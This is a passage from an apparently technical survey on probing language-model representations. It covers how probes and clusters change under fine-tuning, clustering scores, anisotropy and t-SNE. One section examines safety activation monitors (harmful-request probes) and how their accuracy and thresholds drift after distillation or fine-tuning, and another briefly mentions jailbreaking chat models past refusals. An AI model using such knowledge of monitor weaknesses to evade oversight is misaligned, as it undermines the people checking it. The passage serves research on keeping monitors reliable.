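| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Relation between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Nineteen of the 24 changes were smaller than two points. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds moved the scores by about 0.7 points either way, so many of the falls may be noise. By comparison, a randomly initialised BERT scored 6 to 41 F1 points lower. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not cause "catastrophic forgetting" of linguistic structure. The one large gain makes sense, since a model that has learned to parse sentences must have learned a lot about phrases.

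The same researchers also compared BERT's representations before and after fine-tuning. For 5,000 tokens, they computed how similar each pair of vectors was in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The top layers changed much more on texts from the fine-tuning data set than on Wikipedia sentences. Because the probes used other corpora, they may have understated how much fine-tuning changed BERT's representations of the texts it was fine-tuned on.

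Mosbach and colleagues found larger changes, using 390 linear probes on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The swapped-words test gave the same pattern in all three models. In RoBERTa's upper six layers, fine-tuning on grammaticality raised accuracy by 5.35 points with the vector of the first token (RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]) and by 1.74 points with the average of all tokens. Fine-tuning on sentiment lowered accuracy by 7.22 and 4.87 points, respectively.

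The pooling method often mattered more than the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gains with [CLS] were generally not large enough to significantly beat the original model with averaged token vectors. Pooling could also hide a loss. In one test, the probe had to detect whether the two halves of a sentence had been swapped. After sentiment fine-tuning, RoBERTa's upper-layer accuracy on this test fell by 3.83 points with averaging but only 0.63 with [CLS], because the original model had done poorly with [CLS] and had little accuracy to lose.

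To explain the gains, Mosbach and colleagues examined the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa through the [CLS] vector, attention from that token spread more evenly over the sentence in the last three layers. That attention changed little when they fine-tuned through the average of the token vectors instead. These results support the idea that the model gathers existing information into the token that its new classification layer uses.

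Mosbach and colleagues also attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned networks and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose more after sentiment fine-tuning than after grammaticality fine-tuning, and most of the damage was in the last layers. So the upper layers had changed considerably, but perplexity could not show whether sentiment fine-tuning had removed the linguistic information or had only made it impossible to separate with a flat boundary, and they left that question open.

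A third possibility is that the information remains in another layer. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They trained linear probes for part of speech, phrase boundaries and word meaning on every layer, and checked selectivity with control tasks. In BERT, probe accuracy generally fell only above layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to fall at layer 5 and eventually dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Merchant and colleagues' reassuring result may therefore be partly specific to BERT.

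The network still contained the information, however. Durrani and colleagues ranked neurons, their term for the individual numbers in the vectors of all layers, by their weight in a part-of-speech probe. A probe using only the top 5% of neurons still reached at least 94.7% accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning. But the information became less redundant in RoBERTa and XLNet. With the bottom 5% of neurons, a probe reached 95.3% on the original RoBERTa but only 60.4% after sentiment fine-tuning. For XLNet, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, while for BERT it hardly changed (94.9% to 94.2%).

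The upper layers of RoBERTa were also not very important for sentiment. Removing the top six layers lowered SST-2 accuracy from 92.2% to 92.0%, while removing the bottom six lowered it to 83.7%. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have reported a severe loss of grammatical information, even though the lower half of the network still held almost all of it.

### Old probes on updated models

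Unlike these studies, Tsatsos tested whether an existing probe keeps working after fine-tuning, applying harmful-request probes from four base models both to the reasoning models DeepSeek had distilled from them and to the original developers' instruction-tuned chat models. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, although fine-tuning rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by up to 35 degrees.

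Part of the explanation is that a movement $u$ at right angles to the probe's weights $w$ has $w \cdot u = 0$, so it doesn't change the probe's score. The vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so fine-tuning can move them in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. The sideways spread in the two-number example is a movement of this kind.

Even a turn that does affect the scores costs less than the angle suggests. Let $d'$ be the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, then

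$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and a turn of $\theta$ leaves the old probe with a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. On the model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, a fresh probe scored 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.09. A turn of 35 degrees leaves 82% of that, or an AUROC of 0.886. The transferred probe in fact scored 0.897.

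On all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than the cosine predicts. This fits the idea that part of the turn was at right angles to the weights. But the evidence is weak, because results on the instruction-tuned models ranged from 7 points below the prediction to 8 above it. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. The turn was also not specific to safety, since distillation turned 38 control directions by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built these from labels irrelevant to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

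The measured change in AUROC also depends on the comparison. The transferred probes lost almost nothing relative to the base model. But fresh probes on the successors beat both the base model's probes, by 0.003 to 0.052, and the transferred probes, by 0.006 to 0.033, in all eight cases. Harmful and harmless prompts had apparently become slightly easier to separate, while the old boundary had become slightly less suitable, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With so few prompts, a real loss is also possible. The confidence intervals for the distilled models extend to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that they are too narrow because the folds share training data.

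On OR-Bench, whose prompts were not used in training, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. However, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A monitoring system that kept the same probe and threshold would therefore have raised more false alarms after distillation, even though the probe ranked prompts almost as well as before.

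It is also unclear how much of the signal that survived fine-tuning concerned harm. On OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts sound alarming, some of the probes were only slightly better than a text-only classifier. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. The probes may have transferred partly because the successors still represent alarming vocabulary in the same way, which neither kind of fine-tuning was likely to change much.

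Other researchers have found that transfer often fails. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested several safety-related probes across open-weight models and kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, largely preserved the probes' performance, but fine-tuning often degraded it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast on XSTest. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on only 256 examples from a refusal data set lowered frozen probes' performance by 8.1 points.

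The number of training examples evidently does not predict the damage, since DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000. In Duan's study, probes for compliance or refusal were comparatively stable, and probes for private personal information suffered most. This counts against the idea that refusal training is more harmful to a safety probe because it acts directly on the distinction between safe and unsafe requests. Duan recommends retesting every probe after fine-tuning and repairing it by realigning the new vectors with the old ones, which needs no labels. If this repair works, the property had moved but was still decodable.

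Probe accuracy also depends on which tokens the vectors come from. In *Represented but misread*, authorship probes transferred well from base to post-trained models on the tokens of the text itself, with an average loss in $d'$ across models of at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts hardly at all. New probes trained at that position still detected authorship, but in four of the six model families they did so less well than before post-training on at least one set of texts. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of raw prompts, so those probes used tokens of the text itself, where transfer is better.

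### When the labels or the beliefs change as well

Transfer is harder to interpret if fine-tuning may also have changed the correct answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked base models questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They gave each base model "This document describes" followed by the country's name, and trained a linear regression to predict the model's numerical answer from the last token's vector. They then applied the regression unchanged to the instruction-tuned version, and compared the regression's predictions with the answers that version gave when jailbroken (prompted in a way that got round its refusals).

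For many questions about countries and occupations, the transferred probes did about as well as fresh ones, which supports Shrivastava and Holtzman's conclusion that some of the refused information persists through instruction tuning. The transferred probes often failed for political figures and invented names, but fresh probes frequently failed there too, so the failures do not show that instruction tuning changed the representations. The transferred probes were also trained to predict the base model's answers but tested against the chat model's, so the correlation would fall if the two models simply gave different answers.

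Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used fixed probes to track a deliberate change in models' beliefs. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented invented entities, such as an organisation called Nexus Research, as real. In one condition they fine-tuned the chat model directly. In the other, called grafting, they fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. Their probes were logistic regressions trained on the unmodified chat model's vectors for 1,600 true and false statements on unrelated topics, including cities, translations and number comparisons.

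Nutter and colleagues applied the frozen probes to true and false statements with no system prompt. AUROC on Qwen3-14B fell from 0.978 to 0.949 after grafting and to 0.899 after direct fine-tuning. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.982 to 0.979 after grafting and to 0.939 after direct fine-tuning. The probes were also used on statements that some entity exists, to estimate the probability that the entity was real. In the unmodified Qwen model, this probability was 30.0 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones. The gap shrank to 18.6 points after grafting and 9.7 after direct fine-tuning.

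The gap could have narrowed because the model had become more likely to treat made-up entities as real, or because the probe no longer fitted the model's vectors. Probably both are true. Nutter and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to answers such as "real" and "fictional", and that gap also narrowed, because made-up entities became more credible. But the gap measured by the probes narrowed mainly because the credibility of real entities fell, from 76% to 60% after direct fine-tuning, while that of made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%. Since the probes also lost accuracy on unrelated facts, some of this narrowing is probably measurement error. Training a new probe on the same unrelated facts would show how much.

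### Behaviour can change before representations do

It is hard to know what a model should represent when it is trained on natural text, so Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language whose structure they knew completely. In the main experiment, each sentence starts as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace each symbol with an ordered pair of symbols, and four rounds of replacement produce 16 tokens. At each level, every symbol has six alternative rules, which act like synonyms. No pair can come from two different symbols, so each sentence has exactly one derivation.

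After a million steps of pre-training, they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sentences made with the rest. Nothing in this fine-tuning explicitly penalised the deleted rules, which simply no longer occurred. Luo and colleagues then followed the model's behaviour and its representations separately. For behaviour, they let the model generate sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. For representations, they took a sentence $x$, replaced one rule in it with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the two vectors:

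$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\big].$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is a standardised vector of $d$ numbers, and $q^R$ is close to 1 if the model represents the two synonyms the same way.

They also trained a new linear probe at each checkpoint to identify a hidden symbol. The training sentences used only the surviving rules, while in the test sentences the hidden symbol used a deleted rule. High accuracy therefore requires the vectors for deleted rules to still lie on the same side of the probe's boundary as those of their surviving synonyms, which is a stronger condition than decodability.

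The deleted rules fell from half of the model's output to almost none early in fine-tuning. Both $q^R$ and the probe's accuracy stayed near 1 until orders of magnitude more steps had passed. During this interval, the model could still use a deleted rule in the preceding text to predict what came next.

Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of behaviour to weight updates that keep the same direction, and the loss of representation to updates in random directions. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps share a direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. In runs with three learning rates, the loss of behaviour followed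 the $1/\eta$ pattern and the loss of representation followed the $1/\eta^2$ pattern. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the behaviour disappear about three times as fast and the representation about nine times as fast. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the loss of representation, but the behaviour still changed.

Within this interval, fine-tuning became harder to undo even while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1. Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full grammar and found that the time it took to relearn the deleted rules had begun to increase.

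For a test on natural language, they pre-trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output before step 100. They also compared the model's vectors for coherent French sentences with its vectors for the same sentences with their inner words shuffled. The two became much more similar only after step 100, which suggests that the model had begun to lose its ability to process French sentences. French returned at once when they resumed bilingual training before that point, and more slowly when they resumed it later. The same test with English and Turkish gave similar results. In two small code models, the output changed before the representations only in some cases.

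The delay is much shorter here than in the artificial grammar. A hundred steps in this experiment are about 3.3 million tokens, and many ordinary fine-tuning runs are longer than that. So representations may survive a short run but not a long one. Run length could also help explain the results of Durrani and colleagues. Linguistic information survived in the upper layers after fine-tuning on STS, RTE and MRPC, which have only a few thousand training examples each. It faded after fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, which have tens or hundreds of thousands. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic information, but the models fine-tuned on those tasks may also have had far fewer updates.

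### Interpreting a rise, a fall or no change

A rise in a fresh probe's accuracy is unsurprising if the researcher fine-tuned the model on the same property, as in many of Zhou and Srikumar's comparisons. The model may now compute the property or make it easier to extract. If the rise disappears when the researcher averages over tokens or probes a lower layer, the information has probably just moved to the token or layer originally probed. The property may also correlate with the fine-tuning labels. For example, if a model is fine-tuned to classify sentiment and most horror films in the training set had bad reviews, a genre probe could improve because sentiment had become more prominent. Testing the probe on reviews with equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts in every genre would reveal this.

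When a newly trained probe's accuracy falls after fine-tuning, the model may still encode the property in another layer, in other tokens or nonlinearly. Probing every layer, averaging vectors across tokens and using a small neural network as the probe can test these possibilities. Training the probe on more examples would show whether the property has only become harder to learn, and control tasks would show whether the original probe relied on recognising words. If none of these checks explains the drop, researchers can briefly retrain the model on suitable text. If it regains the ability faster than a model that never had it learns it, this suggests that something useful remained in the weights, even if no probe could find it in the vectors.

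If a transferred probe's accuracy falls but its AUROC does not, the threshold is wrong for the fine-tuned model. If both fall, a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model will show whether the property moved or became less decodable, provided that the labels are still correct for that model.

Unchanged accuracy is the easiest result to overinterpret. The probe may have been near 100% from the start, or the test texts may have been too unlike the fine-tuning data for their vectors to change much. Testing on harder examples and on texts from the fine-tuning domain can rule out these explanations. For a transferred probe, comparison with a newly trained one will show whether greater separation between the classes has hidden the old probe's poorer fit. The vectors may also have moved far at right angles to the probe's weights, which researchers can detect only by comparing the vectors directly.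 A fall of several points can easily go undetected with a small test set, so the confidence interval has to exclude any loss large enough to matter.

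## How does clustering without labels work, and what does its score establish?

Label-free clustering groups a model's vectors by how close together they are, so it can reveal groups that nobody has labelled. But most clustering algorithms return groups for any vectors, even randomly scattered ones, so the researcher needs a score to judge the groups. These scores all depend on the distances between vectors, and in some language models a few of the numbers in each vector largely determine those distances.

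### How the algorithms form groups

K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, $k$. It then looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters,

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert h_i - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ the average of its vectors. The algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centres, often vectors picked at random from the data, and alternates two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its vectors. Neither step can increase $J$, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

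Suppose the vectors of five reviews had only one number each: 0, 2, 6, 7 and 8. With starting centres at 0 and 2, k-means first puts the review at 0 in one cluster and the other four in a second. The centres move to 0 and 5.75, and $J$ is 20.75. The review at 2 is now closer to 0 than to 5.75, so it changes cluster, the centres move to 1 and 7, and $J$ falls to 4. After that nothing changes. With unlucky starting centres, k-means can stop at a grouping worse than the best one, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

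The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat and runs halfway between their centres, so the algorithm suits compact, roughly round groups of similar size. It can't separate a ring from a group inside the ring, and it may cut a long, thin group in half.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains. The shapes it finds depend on the linkage, the rule for measuring distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, so it can follow a ring or a crescent, but a few stray points can also join two groups that should stay separate. Ward linkage merges the pair of clusters that increases $J$ least, and tends to find compact groups much like those of k-means. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) compared k-means with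 several linkages on image-recognition networks and chose Ward. Unlike k-means, Ward linkage gives the same result every time.

Density-based methods such as DBSCAN group vectors that lie in crowded regions. The researcher sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Vectors with enough neighbours within the radius form the core of a cluster, core vectors within reach of each other share a cluster, and isolated vectors are left unassigned as noise. DBSCAN can find groups of any shape, and the researcher does not have to specify how many there are. But it works poorly when some groups are much denser than others, because it uses the same radius for all of them. Distances between pairs of vectors also tend to be similar when each vector has thousands of numbers, so a slightly smaller radius can turn most of the data into noise and a slightly larger one can merge everything into one cluster.

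### Scores that use only distances

An internal score judges a grouping by the distances between the vectors alone. The most common is the silhouette score. For each vector $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)},$$

and the score of the grouping is the average of $s_i$ over all vectors. By convention, a vector alone in its cluster gets 0. For the five reviews, with 0 and 2 in one cluster and 6, 7 and 8 in the other, the values are:

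| Review | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |

The average is 0.73. For the first k-means grouping, which had the review at 0 on its own, the average is 0.26. In that grouping, the review at 2 scores −0.6 because it is closer to the other cluster than to the rest of its own.

The silhouette score distinguishes better groupings from worse ones, but it can't show that the data contain groups at all. If points are spread evenly along a line with no gap, k-means with $k = 2$ cuts the line in the middle, and the average silhouette is about 0.63. That is not far below the score of the five reviews, which do have a gap. To guard against this, a researcher can also cluster random vectors drawn from a single Gaussian cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. The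 real data's score is evidence of groups only to the extent that it exceeds the score of the random vectors.

### Scores that compare clusters with labels

An external score measures how well a grouping matches labels that the algorithm never received. Suppose an algorithm sorts eight film reviews into two clusters as follows:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 3 |

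The simplest external score is purity, the share of reviews whose label is the most common one in their cluster. Here it is six out of eight, or 75%. The Rand index is the share of pairs of reviews that are either together in both groupings (same cluster and same label) or apart in both. Of the 28 pairs, 6 are together in both and 10 are apart in both, so the Rand index is 16/28, or 0.57.

Both scores can be badly misleading. If every review had its own cluster, the grouping would contain no information about which reviews belong together. Yet its purity would be 100%, and its Rand index would again be 0.57, because the 16 pairs with different labels would all be split between clusters. With many labels and many clusters, nearly all pairs differ in both label and cluster. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) explains that this is why the Rand index expected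 by chance approaches 1 as the number of clusters grows.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes what chance would produce:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}.$$

The expected value is the average Rand index over all ways of shuffling the reviews among the clusters with the cluster sizes fixed. For the two clusters of four it is 0.51, which gives an ARI of 0.125. For the eight single-review clusters it is 0.57, the same as the actual value, so the ARI is 0.

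Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same correction to the mutual information between a review's cluster $C$ and its label $Y$:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(C;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(C;Y)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(C) + H(Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}[I(C;Y)]}.$$

In the example, knowing a review's cluster gives 0.189 bits of information about its label, while shuffled clusters give 0.115 bits on average. The clusters and the labels each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the AMI is about 0.08. If every review is its own cluster, the clusters give a full bit, but so does every shuffled version, so the AMI is 0.

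| Grouping of the eight reviews | Purity | Rand index | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, split 3–1 and 1–3 | 75% | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Eight clusters of one | 100% | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Four clusters of two, each with one label | 100% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Two clusters of four, each with one label | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third grouping never mixes positive and negative reviews, but it scores well below 1 because it divides them more finely than the labels do. If those smaller clusters matched genres, the low score would be due more to the choice of labels than to any fault in the clusters.

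The correction also removes only the average effect of chance. Dealing the eight reviews at random into two clusters of four gives a split at least as lopsided as 3–1 in 34 of 70 cases, so an ARI of 0.13 from eight reviews is no evidence that the clusters match the labels. The same score from a thousand reviews would be hard to explain by luck.

Comparing adjusted scores across data sets is risky. According to *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*, an ARI of 0.82 on one data set need not mean closer agreement than 0.73 on another, because the baselines may differ. The baseline also depends on what counts as a random grouping. Random groupings can keep the cluster sizes fixed, as above, keep only the number of clusters, or be unrestricted, and *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives different expected values for each case. *Adjusting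 for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) notes that researchers often report both ARI and AMI because they lack guidance on which to use.

### How many clusters?

The k-means objective $J$ can't determine the number of clusters, $k$, because its lowest possible value never rises as $k$ increases and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. Many researchers try a range of values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest silhouette score.

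*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on simulated networks whose true groups were known. Points in a network have links instead of coordinates, so the study defined the distance between two points as one minus the strength of their link. In one test, 600 points were split into three equal groups, with links between 60% of pairs within a group and 10% of pairs across groups. The procedure found the right number of groups in all 200 runs, but it never did when one group contained 80% of the points. The large group then contributed most to the average score, and merging the two small groups usually raised it. The procedure also tended to find too few groups when the groups were weakly separated, and too many in sparse networks, where isolated points became clusters.

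A procedure can choose the correct number of clusters and still assign points to the wrong ones. In one setting with unequal groups, it chose the correct number, three, in 71% of runs, but the median ARI was only 0.29 because the clusters included points from the wrong groups.

Unlike most of these networks, a set of text vectors has a graded distance between every pair. The closest analogue in the study is a network with a link between every pair. On such networks, the silhouette score always identified the right number of groups, even with one dominant group, as long as links within groups were stronger than all links between groups. It failed again when the two ranges of strength overlapped heavily. Language-model vectors probably resemble the overlapping case more, given silhouettes as low as the 0.044 that Keeman measured for emotions.

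Teng and colleagues also give an example of points in a plane arranged in three concentric rings. The highest silhouette score came from 15 clusters, because points on opposite sides of a ring are far apart and thinner pieces are more compact. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score can therefore split a real group because it is not round.

Others fix the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. Durrani and colleagues used 600 clusters at every layer. Nguyen and Kornblith used between one and ten times the number of known classes, to allow for finer distinctions than the labels recorded. Neither choice is more correct, but a result that appears at only one value of $k$ deserves little trust.

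### Narrow cones and oversized coordinates

All these algorithms and internal scores depend on distance reflecting similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found reason to doubt this in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between randomly chosen words would be 0. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Such vectors are anisotropic, meaning they lie in a narrow cone. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would be high if vectors were spread evenly, but where random words average 0.99, it would mean the two uses are unusually different. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from every similarity.

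Much of the cone comes from a few coordinates. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated each coordinate's contribution. They found that one to five coordinates dominated in later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two XLNet layers, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others were close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

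Given these figures, if such a coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99, even if their other 767 numbers were unrelated. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance would not change, because the large values cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. But if the coordinate varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 20, it would contribute almost as much to the average squared Euclidean distance as the other 767 coordinates together. Subtracting the mean vector removes a large constant but leaves the variance unchanged.

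Timkey and van Schijndel found both problems. When they deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the similarities computed without it explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The figure was 23% when they deleted three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The large coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to whether a token came first in the input. A clustering of raw token vectors could therefore have a high silhouette score just because it separates punctuation or first tokens from everything else. Yet in GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these coordinates to zero barely changed word predictions.

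Later models vary widely. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts was about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for a Pythia model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were between 30 and 40.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) shows how much one coordinate can distort cosine similarity. The researchers computed a direction for negation in each model's vectors, separately for English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. In Gemma-3-4B, the four directions had an average cosine of 0.96, which looks like near-perfect agreement. But one coordinate made up 85% to 93% of their squared length, and removing it lowered the cosine to 0.64. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, removing the dominant coordinate raised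 the cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. In the Qwen and Llama models tested, removing the largest coordinate made almost no difference. The dominant coordinate in the Gemma models also had little to do with negation. When the researchers added or subtracted the Gemma directions to reverse the meaning of translations, success rates with and without that coordinate differed by less than one percentage point on average.

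A dominant coordinate can make the data nearly one-dimensional, and splitting points along a line into two halves yields a high silhouette score even when there are no groups. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, estimated that GPT-2's sentence vectors effectively use about two of their 768 dimensions. Comparing silhouette scores before and after fine-tuning has the same problem, because the score could change considerably if fine-tuning only shrank or enlarged one such coordinate.

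### Distance, standardisation, components and layer

Suppose 1,000 film reviews are each represented by a vector of two numbers, with 250 reviews at each of the points (100, 1), (−100, 1), (100, −1) and (−100, −1). The first number reflects length, and the second is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. With $k = 2$, k-means separates long reviews from short ones. The silhouette score is above 0.99, and the AMI between the clusters and sentiment is practically 0.

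Standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, turns the four points into the corners of a square. Length and sentiment now matter equally, so k-means could divide the reviews by either, depending on where it starts. With $k = 4$ it could recover all four groups. Standardisation removed the advantage that length had from its larger numbers, but this doesn't show that sentiment is important, because a coordinate that contained only noise would have been given the same weight.

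Standardisation often helps in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosine similarity between words' representations with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Standardisation improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had matched the ratings much less closely than the middle ones, then matched them about as well.

Another option is to change the distance measure. Parupudi tested 19 measures on 19 text encoders by comparing the similarity of sentence pairs with reference labels. On the ten encoders whose variance was well spread, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. On the other nine, where a few directions dominated the variance, a measure based on the rank order of the coordinates raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. Ranking helps because it ignores how much larger an extreme value is than the rest.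 The study didn't test clustering itself, but the same problem affects clustering algorithms that rely on these similarities.

Many researchers reduce the vectors by principal component analysis (PCA) before clustering. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the top few components makes clustering faster and may remove noise. But in the example with 1,000 reviews, keeping one component would preserve length and delete sentiment. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two components held between 50% and 90% of the variance in layers with very large values, whereas in models without such values it took hundreds. Running PCA on raw vectors from a layer with very large values may therefore leave little except the oversized coordinates.

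The opposite approach is to discard the top components. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the nine crowded encoders, the correlation between cosine and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect on the advantage of other measures over cosine, so the gain did not come just from having fewer dimensions. But on the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. No fixed rule about top components can therefore suit every model, and fine-tuning may move a model from one type to the other.

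A more elaborate option is to learn the reduction. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) clustered word vectors from multilingual BERT and compared the clusters with 45 parts of speech. Plain k-means reached 72.4% accuracy, measured like purity, and varied by about 2.9 points between runs. Compressing the vectors first with a small neural network raised accuracy to 75.3%, and training that network further to produce distinct clusters raised it to 77.6%. The labels played no part in training, so the better match with grammar is a real finding. A better silhouette score would not have been a real finding, because the last step pulls vectors towards cluster centres and would create compact groups in almost any data.

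The score also depends on which layer is clustered. Nguyen and Kornblith found the best match between clusters and classes a few layers before the output in a VGG image network, but at the end of a ResNet. Gupta and colleagues found that clusters matched grammar best in BERT's middle layers. As with probes, trying every layer and reporting only the best one makes the result look better than it is.

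Even identical choices can give different clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same image network three times from different random starting weights. The AMI between the clusters and the true classes was very similar in each run, but the ARI between the clusters of different runs was low in most layers, meaning that the networks had grouped the images differently. An AMI that stays the same after fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out a complete reorganisation of the clusters.

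### Why a t-SNE picture is not evidence of separation

Papers on clustering often include a two-dimensional picture of the vectors with coloured islands of points. Most such pictures come from t-SNE or the related method UMAP. For every pair of vectors, t-SNE converts the distance $d_{ij}$ into a probability that $j$ is a neighbour of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

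The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to the density of points around $i$. The method then arranges the points on a page so that their neighbour probabilities there, computed by a different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE picture, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. But it can greatly change how separate the clusters are. For example, if all distances are 2 within two clusters and 7 between them, the silhouette is 0.71. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.2 and 12.2, and the silhouette falls to 0.16. Adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.002.

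Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose own score is arbitrarily close to 0. They also used t-SNE to plot a real set of single-cell measurements and a far less separated imitation of it, and the two plots looked almost the same. UMAP plots of the two data sets were also similar.

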